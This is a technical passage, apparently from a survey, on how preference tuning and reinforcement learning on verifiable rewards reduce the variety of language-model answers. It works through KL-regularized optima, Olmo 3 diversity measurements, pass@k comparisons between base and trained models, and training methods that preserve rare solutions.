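In preference tuning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference model. The reference is the model as it stood before this stage, usually after fine-tuning on example answers, and staying close to it helps to keep the text coherent. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximize the average of

*R*(*y*) − β log(*π*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

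over the answers *y* that the model in training writes. Here *R*(*y*) is the reward for an answer, *π*(*y*) is the probability that this model writes it, and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the reference would. The average of log(*π*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. It and the α below have nothing to do with the α and β in Henrich's model.

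A short rearrangement gives the best possible model. Let *Z* be the sum of *q*(*y*)e^(*R*(*y*)/β) over all answers, and define

*G*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) e^(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The quantity to maximize then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between *π* and *G*. Since *Z* does not depend on *π*, the quantity is largest when that divergence is zero, so the best model is *G*.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that the model cannot collapse completely onto one answer if the reference gives every answer some probability, because the optimum does too. But some of those probabilities can be too small to matter. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher. At the optimum, the higher-reward answer is 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 0.1, about 22,000 times if β is 0.01, and more than 10⁴³ times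 if β is 0.001. In the last case, no practical number of copies would be likely to produce the other answer.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used setting for β. They also point out that when two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A rare answer that is as good as a common one therefore remains rare. From these two results they argue that the usual objective favours a single peak even if training works perfectly.

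The formula allows other outcomes too. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the better of two good answers was the rarer one, and the optimum gave both the same probability when β was about 0.13. When good answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the variety the reference model had among them, so equal rewards alone cannot explain why a model's answers become less varied.

In practice, training can narrow a model's outputs even when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. The formula for the optimum does not explain this unless 2 was already extremely rare.

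Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model of training, each answer gains at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and the rest are wrong. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. The common one gains at a rate of 0.12 and the rare one at 0.04, so the gap between them widens.

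A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward the reference, so Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is unavoidable under this objective is too strong for models trained with one. The advantage also shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, so when the rewards are equal, the gap widens more and more slowly.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favour common answers, if raters prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α log *q*(*y*), so that an answer gains reward simply by being likely under the base model. Putting this into the formula for *G* turns e^(α log *q*/β) into *q*^(α/β), and the optimum becomes proportional to

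*q*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness/β)

Among equally useful answers, this is the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose the reference distribution gives three equally good ideas probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the effective number of ideas, calculated from the entropy, falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

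Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to judge the answer that was more probable under a base model to be more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These estimates are good evidence that the preference exists, but they do not show how much it narrows a model. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7. But Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If α is for the average over a 100-token answer, the power is only about 1.06.

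The formula applies to individual texts, but a searcher cares about ideas. Suppose one idea has a probability of 50%, spread evenly over ten wordings, and another has a probability of 20% in a single stock phrase. Cubing the probability of each text makes the stock phrase more than six times as likely as all ten wordings of the first idea combined. Preference tuning could therefore favour ideas with a standard wording, even over ideas the base model proposed more often.

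### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Raters also disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyzes the case where a fraction *p* of raters prefer one answer and the rest prefer another. The usual reward model sets the difference between the two rewards to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal tuned model gives the first answer (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β) times as often as the second.

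Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so this power, 1/β, is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and β is 0.1, the model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

One of their examples is a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates. If 40% of the preferred solutions in the training data use coordinates and 60% use classical constructions, a model at the optimum for β = 0.1 would try coordinates in about 1.7% of attempts. Ten copies would then have about a 16% chance of trying them at least once, while ten copies that kept the 40% share would almost certainly do so. A million copies would try coordinates about 17,000 times. With β = 0.01, coordinates would appear about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so even a million copies would almost certainly never try them.

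A stronger penalty carries the opposite risk, that the tuned model will keep favoring the reference's usual answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference nearly always gives one of two answers. Under the paper's formula, which corresponds to a β of 1, if the reference gives an unusual answer 1% of the time and 80% of raters prefer it, the tuned model still gives it only about 4% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same ratings would raise it to 99.99%, so one answer dominates in both cases.

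All these formulas describe the end point of perfect training. Developers normally stop much earlier, so only measurements on real models can show how much variety they lose.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Early measurements gave mixed results. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of its responses to general instructions. Other researchers attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training, often after studying different models.

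*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity stage by stage, which was possible because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model as it stood after each stage. The study compared 13 versions with 7 billion weights each, all descended from the same base model. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. The main measure of diversity was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt.

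The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from a wider mixture of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 sets of tasks.

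| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 | none |
| Preference optimization | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity kept | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Most of the Think line's loss of diversity occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. That stage has no raters, reward or KL penalty, so neither raters' taste for familiar text nor the amplification of majorities can have caused it. Training on examples moves a model toward their distribution, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this distribution was narrow because the examples came from two related teacher models.

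The Instruct line supports this explanation. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost most of its diversity, and a second round of fine-tuning on the wider mixture restored a median of 40% of the loss. Preference optimization then removed much of the restored diversity. It may have had little effect on the Think line only because there was little diversity left to remove. However, the two lines differed in several ways besides the number of teachers, so the comparison does not prove that narrow data caused the difference.

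Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers more alike. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they had to answer at once. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but diversity hardly changed. It recovered most in story writing, where the embedding distance rose by 0.046, after training had lowered it from 0.54 to 0.20.

They conclude from this that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it tested only the removal of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that, in a tuned model, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety can therefore remain in the weights even when it does not appear in the outputs of separate copies given a plain prompt.

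The averages come from one family of fairly small models, all sampled at temperature 0.6. The base model's recommended setting is 1.0, so its answers are probably more varied in normal use than the comparison shows. Sixteen answers per prompt provide almost no evidence about how post-training affects very rare ideas.

### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

A model that stops making mistakes will also score lower on diversity, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from one another. Losing those wrong answers does not hinder invention. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both over all the answers and over only the correct ones, using six sets of tasks where a program can check the answers. If diversity drops in the first measurement but not in the second, the drop came from removing errors.

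The share of the drop that remained among correct answers varied widely between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and between 57% and 64% on three sets of mathematics problems. It was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and below 10% on HumanEval, another programming set. A separate comparison of program structure indicated that the Think model's correct HumanEval programs were built similarly, so embeddings may miss some of the narrowing in code.

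School mathematics problems usually have one standard method, and even the base model's correct answers to them varied little. It got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and by a measure based on embeddings, those were equivalent to about 1.7 completely different answers. The tuned models got about 15 right, equivalent to 1.3 to 1.6 completely different answers.

The base model's 16 stories had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, while the tuned models' had as much as about 2.6. The tuned models used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model but told more similar stories, so a reader who checked only for repeated wording would have thought that variety had increased.

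Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Much of the base model's variety may therefore have come from weak or incoherent stories. However, GPT-4.1-mini is itself a tuned model and may share the raters' bias toward familiar text.

### Variety among good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models showed more of this diversity than base models or models that had only been fine-tuned on examples, although their outputs were often less varied when the threshold was not applied, particularly after reinforcement learning.

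Both results can be true because good answers from a base model may be varied but scarce. For example, 10% of a base model's answers might be usable and spread evenly over 50 ideas, while 80% of a tuned model's answers might be usable and spread evenly over 20.

| Answers | Different usable ideas, base model | Different usable ideas, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 20 |
| 250 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 20 |
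| 10,000 | 50 | 20 |

The tuned model finds more ideas in a small set of answers because fewer of its answers are unusable. The base model overtakes it at about 250 answers and eventually finds all 50 ideas. A measurement on a small number of outputs could favour the tuned model even if the base model were better for a search with a million copies. The larger search would also have to reject 900,000 unusable answers, which is practical only with a quick and reliable test.

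Fine-tuning can also correct a model whose answers vary too little or too much. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety with what they call the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people.

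Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models, using answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after enough fine-tuning on people's answers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were instead of exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning and moved toward 1 from both sides.

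A theorem in the paper explains why. Let *C* be the chance that two answers match. The difference between the model's *C* and people's *C* is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's. If people have a *C* of 0.1, equivalent to ten equally common answers, and the divergence is 0.01, the model's *C* is at most 0.2, equivalent to at least five equally common answers. Fine-tuning on examples reduces this divergence, so enough data must bring the two values of *C* together.

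This agrees with the losses in Olmo 3. A model learns the variety of the examples it imitates, so fine-tuning on answers from thousands of people can widen its range, while fine-tuning on answers from two other models can narrow it. This remedy would be harder to apply to invention because unsolved problems don't come with thousands of good human solutions, whereas surveys and programming exercises have many human answers to the same question. Training on varied solutions to old problems might help with new ones, but these experiments did not test that.

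### When prompts stop working

A narrow default matters less if a prompt can still bring out the alternatives. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also damages a model's ability to give those alternatives when prompted. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such contrasts, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side and, in a separate run, the other. They then gave the models new questions, either with no guidance or with an explicit instruction to answer from one side.

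With no guidance, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. At first they could still take the other side when instructed to, but this ability declined as training continued, even on topics that the training questions had not covered. Fine-tuning on examples, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all had the same effect, and in the methods that use a KL penalty, weakening it made the decline worse. The ability lasted longer in free-form answers but eventually declined there too.

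Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing the instruction or failing to understand it. They described one side's values and asked the models which of the two answers matched. On most of the questions where instructions failed, the models also could not identify the matching answer. Further training on identification alone restored much of the models' ability to take either side and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

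For a user of many copies, this second kind of loss is more serious than a narrow default, because assigning different personas or approaches works only if the model can recognize what each one requires. The experiment was deliberately extreme in training each model on one side of one contrast, and it concerned values instead of technical methods. The result might help explain why ordinary personas added less variety to GPT-5.6 Sol than to GPT-4o in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested that connection.

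### Whether base models make better inventors

Base models are clearly more varied, but the evidence that they would invent more is weak. For short problems with a reliable test, many attempts can make up for their mistakes. On the school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the Think model on 93%, yet every version got at least one of 16 attempts right on 94% to 97% of the problems. (The effect of reinforcement learning on harder problems is a separate question.)

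Lower accuracy matters more in long projects. Suppose an invention takes ten steps and nobody can check the work until the end. A base model copy that gets each step right 56% of the time completes all ten in about 0.3% of attempts, while a tuned copy that gets each step right 93% of the time does so in about 48%. The base model would need far more useful ideas to overcome that difference. If someone can check each step, the base model can retry the steps it fails, and its disadvantage becomes much smaller.

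Developers may be able to tune a model on preferences and still get varied answers. Slocum and colleagues change the tuning objective so that one constant controls how varied the model's answers are and another controls how closely it follows the reference model. They report better results on difficult mathematics problems when the model has many attempts. Their method also kept text coherent. An ordinarily tuned model produced many strings that were not words when its temperature was raised to 1.4 to reach a similar level of diversity.

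GX-Chen and colleagues instead take the answers that pass a quality threshold and add exactly enough reward to the rarer ones to make all the passing answers equally likely at the optimum. They trained models this way to output 1 or 2, and many of the models gave both numbers about equally often.

They also tried the method on drug discovery, using a model that proposes molecules and a program that scores how well each should bind to its target and how easily chemists could make it. In one task, with the same number of evaluations, the method found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But it did not find more chemical structures that were broadly different from each other, averaging 59 compared with 67, so the gain came from more molecules of similar kinds.

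## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning

RLVR trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Its effect on repeated attempts is easier to measure than that of preference tuning, because researchers can count how many problems a model solves as the number of attempts grows. The training could make copies succeed more often on problems that the base model already solves occasionally, and it could also let them solve problems that the base model would practically never solve. When attempts take few resources and the test is reliable, only the second effect increases what a large number of copies can achieve.

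### How training concentrates probability

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, typically eight or sixteen. Over many rounds, training makes the right answers in each group more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show how much each group contributes. If a share ρ of the answers is right, and some technical limits on the update do not apply, the size of the update is proportional to

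√(ρ(1 − ρ))

This is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when one in eight is. It is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong.

Rare solutions to a single problem are similarly hard to preserve. Suppose a model uses one correct method 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. A group of eight answers will include the common method 94% of the time and the rare one only 8% of the time. When the rare method is absent, it receives no reward and usually loses a little probability, because the common method gains and the probabilities must sum to 1. If it falls to 0.1%, it will appear in fewer than one group in a hundred. A group that includes the rare method can raise its probability again, but the common method is rewarded far more often.

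*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) defines "distribution sharpening" among correct answers as an increase in the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a more probable correct answer and a less probable one. In the example, this ratio starts at 30 to 1. If training raised the probability of the common method to 60% and left the rare one at 1%, the ratio would double. The distribution would be sharper by this definition, but the rare method would be as easy to find as before. Sharpening reduces what many copies can find only if it lowers the absolute probability of some correct answers.

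### Entropy and performance

Entropy measures this concentration during training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming. They compared the average entropy of each model's next-token choices, *H*, with its score on test problems, *R*. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, the two followed the curve

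*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each experiment. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of *b* − *a* when the entropy reaches zero. At that point every copy with the same prompt would write the same answer, so extra copies would add nothing.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to updates that reinforce tokens that already have a high probability. Limiting those updates kept entropy higher and improved the scores, so the curve applies to one way of training rather than to training in general. A later experiment in this section shows that entropy explains only part of the loss of rare solutions.

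### Estimating pass@k

A researcher could measure pass@*k* by drawing *k* answers to each problem and recording whether any of them is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method draws a larger number of answers, *n*, and counts the right ones, *c*. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If 2 of 16 answers are right, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. A simpler calculation puts the observed success rate, one in eight, into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and gives 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the first formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

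Pass@*k* can rank two models differently as *k* changes. In an invented example, a trained model has a 0.9 chance per attempt of solving each of 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its base model has a 0.1 chance per attempt of solving each of 80% of the problems. The trained model scores higher at *k* = 1, but the base model overtakes it as *k* grows.

| Attempts per problem | Trained model | Base model |
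|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 14 | 60% | 62% |
| 50 | 60% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 14 attempts. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a single attempt, while the base model is better for 50 attempts if a reliable test is available.

A base model that overtakes the trained model at 14 attempts may still fall behind it with a million copies. Suppose the trained model also has a 0.1% chance per attempt of solving each of another 25% of the problems. At 256 attempts it would solve about 66% of all the problems, well behind the base model's 80%. At 5,000 attempts it would solve 85% and be ahead again.

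### Base models that overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such crossings in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to competition problems. Sampling at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, they drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME24 and AMC23.

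The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

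The same pattern appeared in programming problems and in mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training. Of about 50 programming problems in one range, both models solved 19, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves. At several points during training, they tested it on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

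| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms that included the GRPO model from step 150, three of the other five models scored slightly above the base model on pass@256. Short training can therefore make a model much more reliable with almost no loss of coverage.

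Average measures of variety could miss a loss of this kind, so the small effect of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3's embedding diversity does not rule one out.

### Why raising the temperature does not restore the lost problems

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model solved fewer problems over many attempts only because it had become too sure of each next token. They raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, this meant going from 0.6 to 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts but still solved fewer problems than the base model. Since the entropies matched, the remaining difference must come from which answers had become improbable.

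Increasing the group from 8 answers to 32 had a similarly small effect. It raised pass@*k* slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. In the earlier example, a group of 32 would contain the 1% method 28% of the time, so most groups would still miss it. Adding a KL penalty (β = 0.001), which is supposed to keep a model close to its reference, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

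Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model both makes this training possible and limits it. A program learning Go can start from random moves and discover new strategies. There are far too many possible texts for a language model to learn that way, so it has to start from what pretraining taught it to write. Most of its attempts stay close to that, and most of those that don't are nonsense and earn no reward.

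They also conclude that the base model can already write all the reasoning that the trained model uses. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, on average per token. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities no higher than those of many of the base model's own answers. This test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Low perplexity is also weak evidence of how many attempts the base model would need to reach a particular solution. A text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹, and how often the model produces the idea in it depends on how many other texts express the same idea.

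By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outscored its base model at every number of attempts. Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their diversity during the same kind of fine-tuning, so it may make a model's answers more alike and still increase the number of problems it can solve.

### Lucky guesses and benchmark ceilings

Large values of *k* give a model many chances to guess. The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program choosing at random would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models do not guess at random, but one whose answers vary more will probably get more right by luck, which could make a base model look better than it is.

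To check whether right answers came from luck, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on problems that they solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning, they found valid derivations for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Luck therefore explains some of the successes on the hardest problems, but not most of them. It is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since it is hard to guess a program that passes a full set of tests.

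A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal any difference. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model already reached 96.2% at 256 attempts, and the models from the six training algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. Even a training method that greatly widened a model's abilities could have gained no more than 3.8 points there. AIME24, by contrast, has only 30 problems, so one extra success moves the score by 3.3 points.

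### Evidence that training can add solutions

Longer training has produced different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model was weak.

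The clearest large-*k* evidence for expansion comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues' *AUXSPEC* (2026). They trained models to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on other problems. On 300 test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%.

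At 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the fine-tuned starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. It was ahead at every number of attempts, and with eight it had already solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. If the training had only made the same set of problems easier, the starting model should have caught up by 256 attempts.

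The reward may explain much of the difference from Yue and colleagues' results. An answer got 0.1 if it did not compile, 0.2 if it compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 if it passed the tests but not a final review by a judge model, and 1 if it was fully acceptable. In 37% of the groups of attempts at specifications, no answer was fully acceptable, so the model would have learned nothing from them under a right-or-wrong reward. With partial credit, answers in 88% of those groups received different scores, so the model could still learn from them. The model also practised repairing its failed answers, using error messages and the judges' comments.

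However, the trained model may have solved some of the 33 problems using reasoning skills that the original Qwen3.8-27B had and the fine-tuned model had partly lost, rather than new abilities. Wang and colleagues compared the trained model only with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general skills, lowering its score on the AIME 2025 competition from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 69.3%.

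The starting model was also still improving, with the last three doublings of *k* adding 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, it would level off at about 91%, still below the trained model, though three numbers are a weak basis for projecting this. The gap between the models fell from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve.

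Judge models helped decide which specifications to accept, both in training and in the test. Over 256 attempts, they have many chances to accept a flawed one. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90, so such errors could explain some of the 33 problems but probably not most. The trained model also did better on Verina, a benchmark that scores specifications against ones written by experts, with a pass@1 of 91.9% compared with 57.3% for the starting model.

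### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher because it finishes its reasoning before it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated this effect from the others in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each was developed from a model that already reasoned at length before answering. Yang gave every model eight attempts at each problem and split the change in pass@1 into three parts.

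Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability is the gain from being right more often among completed answers. Suppose that before training, a model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it completes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, finishing contributes (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points, and reliability contributes 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points.

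The third part, reach, is the closest to new ability. It is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's success on problems that the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction matters because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time.

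With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the combined change in scores from finishing and reliability. On the problems where finishing gave the trained models their advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens, so their lower scores had come from the token limit rather than a lack of knowledge.

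The token limits used in training would also have cut off some starting models' outputs more often than others'. At those limits, the average gains on physics problems were as follows.

| Starting models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Often cut off (4 models) | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Nearly always finished (16 models) | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |

Average reach across the 20 models was only 0.3 points, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. In the physics tests at 16,000 tokens, only the trained model solved the problem in 392 cases, and only the starting model did in 457.

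Yang then examined 144 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its starting model had not. In 121 of these cases, Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at the problem, and it succeeded in 87. Most of the remaining differences disappeared when Yang ran both models again, or were only differences in the form of the answer. Only five of the 144 cases showed real differences in physics. Two of those came from ProRL v2, a successor to the ProRL model that trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science. Long training may therefore add some solutions, but the number of training steps did not predict reach across the models.

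This result may partly reflect the starting models, which had already learned from stronger models or had other training in reasoning, leaving less for reinforcement learning to add. Yang also chose the main physics problems from those that another model could sometimes solve, which made large reach less likely. But reach was still between −0.6 and 1.8 points on a harder set of 671 problems without that filter. Yang counts a problem as unsolved only if the starting model completed every attempt, so some gains on problems it never solved are counted under finishing or reliability instead of reach. Including those problems would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points.

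A count of problems that only one model solves therefore means little when *k* is 8, because most such problems appear by chance in sampling. Wang and colleagues' count of 33 against one at 256 attempts is much harder to explain by chance.

The studies also trained models on different kinds of tasks. The models had already seen a great deal of mathematics and physics in pretraining, and reinforcement learning mostly made them use that knowledge more reliably. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B had barely learned to write Lean specifications before this training, and it was rewarded for partial progress. If these differences explain the results, reinforcement learning could help copies most on unsolved problems where a program can measure progress toward a solution. When only full success is rewarded and success is extremely rare, the training has nothing to reinforce. All of these experiments used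 models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so the results could differ in much larger models.

### Training for many attempts

Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately, although a user with many copies may need only one to succeed. Developers can train for that goal directly. If a model solves a problem with chance ρ, its pass@*K* is 1 − (1 − ρ)^*K*. Thrampoulidis and colleagues differentiate this to show that training on pass@*K* multiplies the usual update for each problem by

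*K*(1 − ρ)^(*K* − 1)

When *K* is 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than one millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. Training therefore gives almost no weight to problems the model usually solves and concentrates on those it usually fails.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, describe the same objective in terms of the credit each answer gets for improving on the best of *K* − 1 others. When answers are either right or wrong, a right answer gets credit only if all the others are wrong. Their method also subtracts a baseline to make the updates less noisy. Compared with an earlier method for training on pass@*K*, it improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for a Qwen model and 2.4% for a Llama model. They also report better results than with GRPO.

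Kim and colleagues change how training adjusts the weights but keep the reward the same. Their method periodically shifts the weights slightly in the direction that worsens performance, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that can be changed slightly with little harm to performance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method limits how much the gap between common and rare correct answers grows. They report higher pass@256 with three versions of group-based training and no loss of accuracy on single attempts.

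These improvements show that developers' choices affect how much rewarding correct answers narrows a model's range of answers. They do not show that a trained model overtook its base model, because the comparisons were with other trained models. A model trained on pass@*K* still cannot learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, unless the reward gives partial credit.

### What pass@k leaves out

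Pass@*k* also does not measure how a model solves a problem. Suppose one model solves a geometry problem in 90% of attempts, always with coordinates. Another solves it with coordinates in 45% of attempts and with a classical construction in another 45%. Their pass@*k* is identical for every *k*, so training on pass@*k* does not reward either model for keeping a second method. On a new problem that can be solved only with a classical construction, the second model's copies might succeed while all of the first model's copies fail.

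The benchmarks also contain only problems for which someone has already written an answer or a test, so they do not measure whether a copy can propose a useful new question or a machine nobody had thought of. A base model that solves more competition problems in 1,000 attempts has kept more of the solutions people already know, but this does not show whether it would also produce more new ideas.

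## Measurements of how often copies make the same mistakes

Researchers can calculate error correlation for any group that has answered the same questions, so they can use it to compare how often copies of a model fail together with how often separate people do. Pass@*k* does not allow this comparison because it measures only what repeated attempts achieve.

### How researchers estimate it

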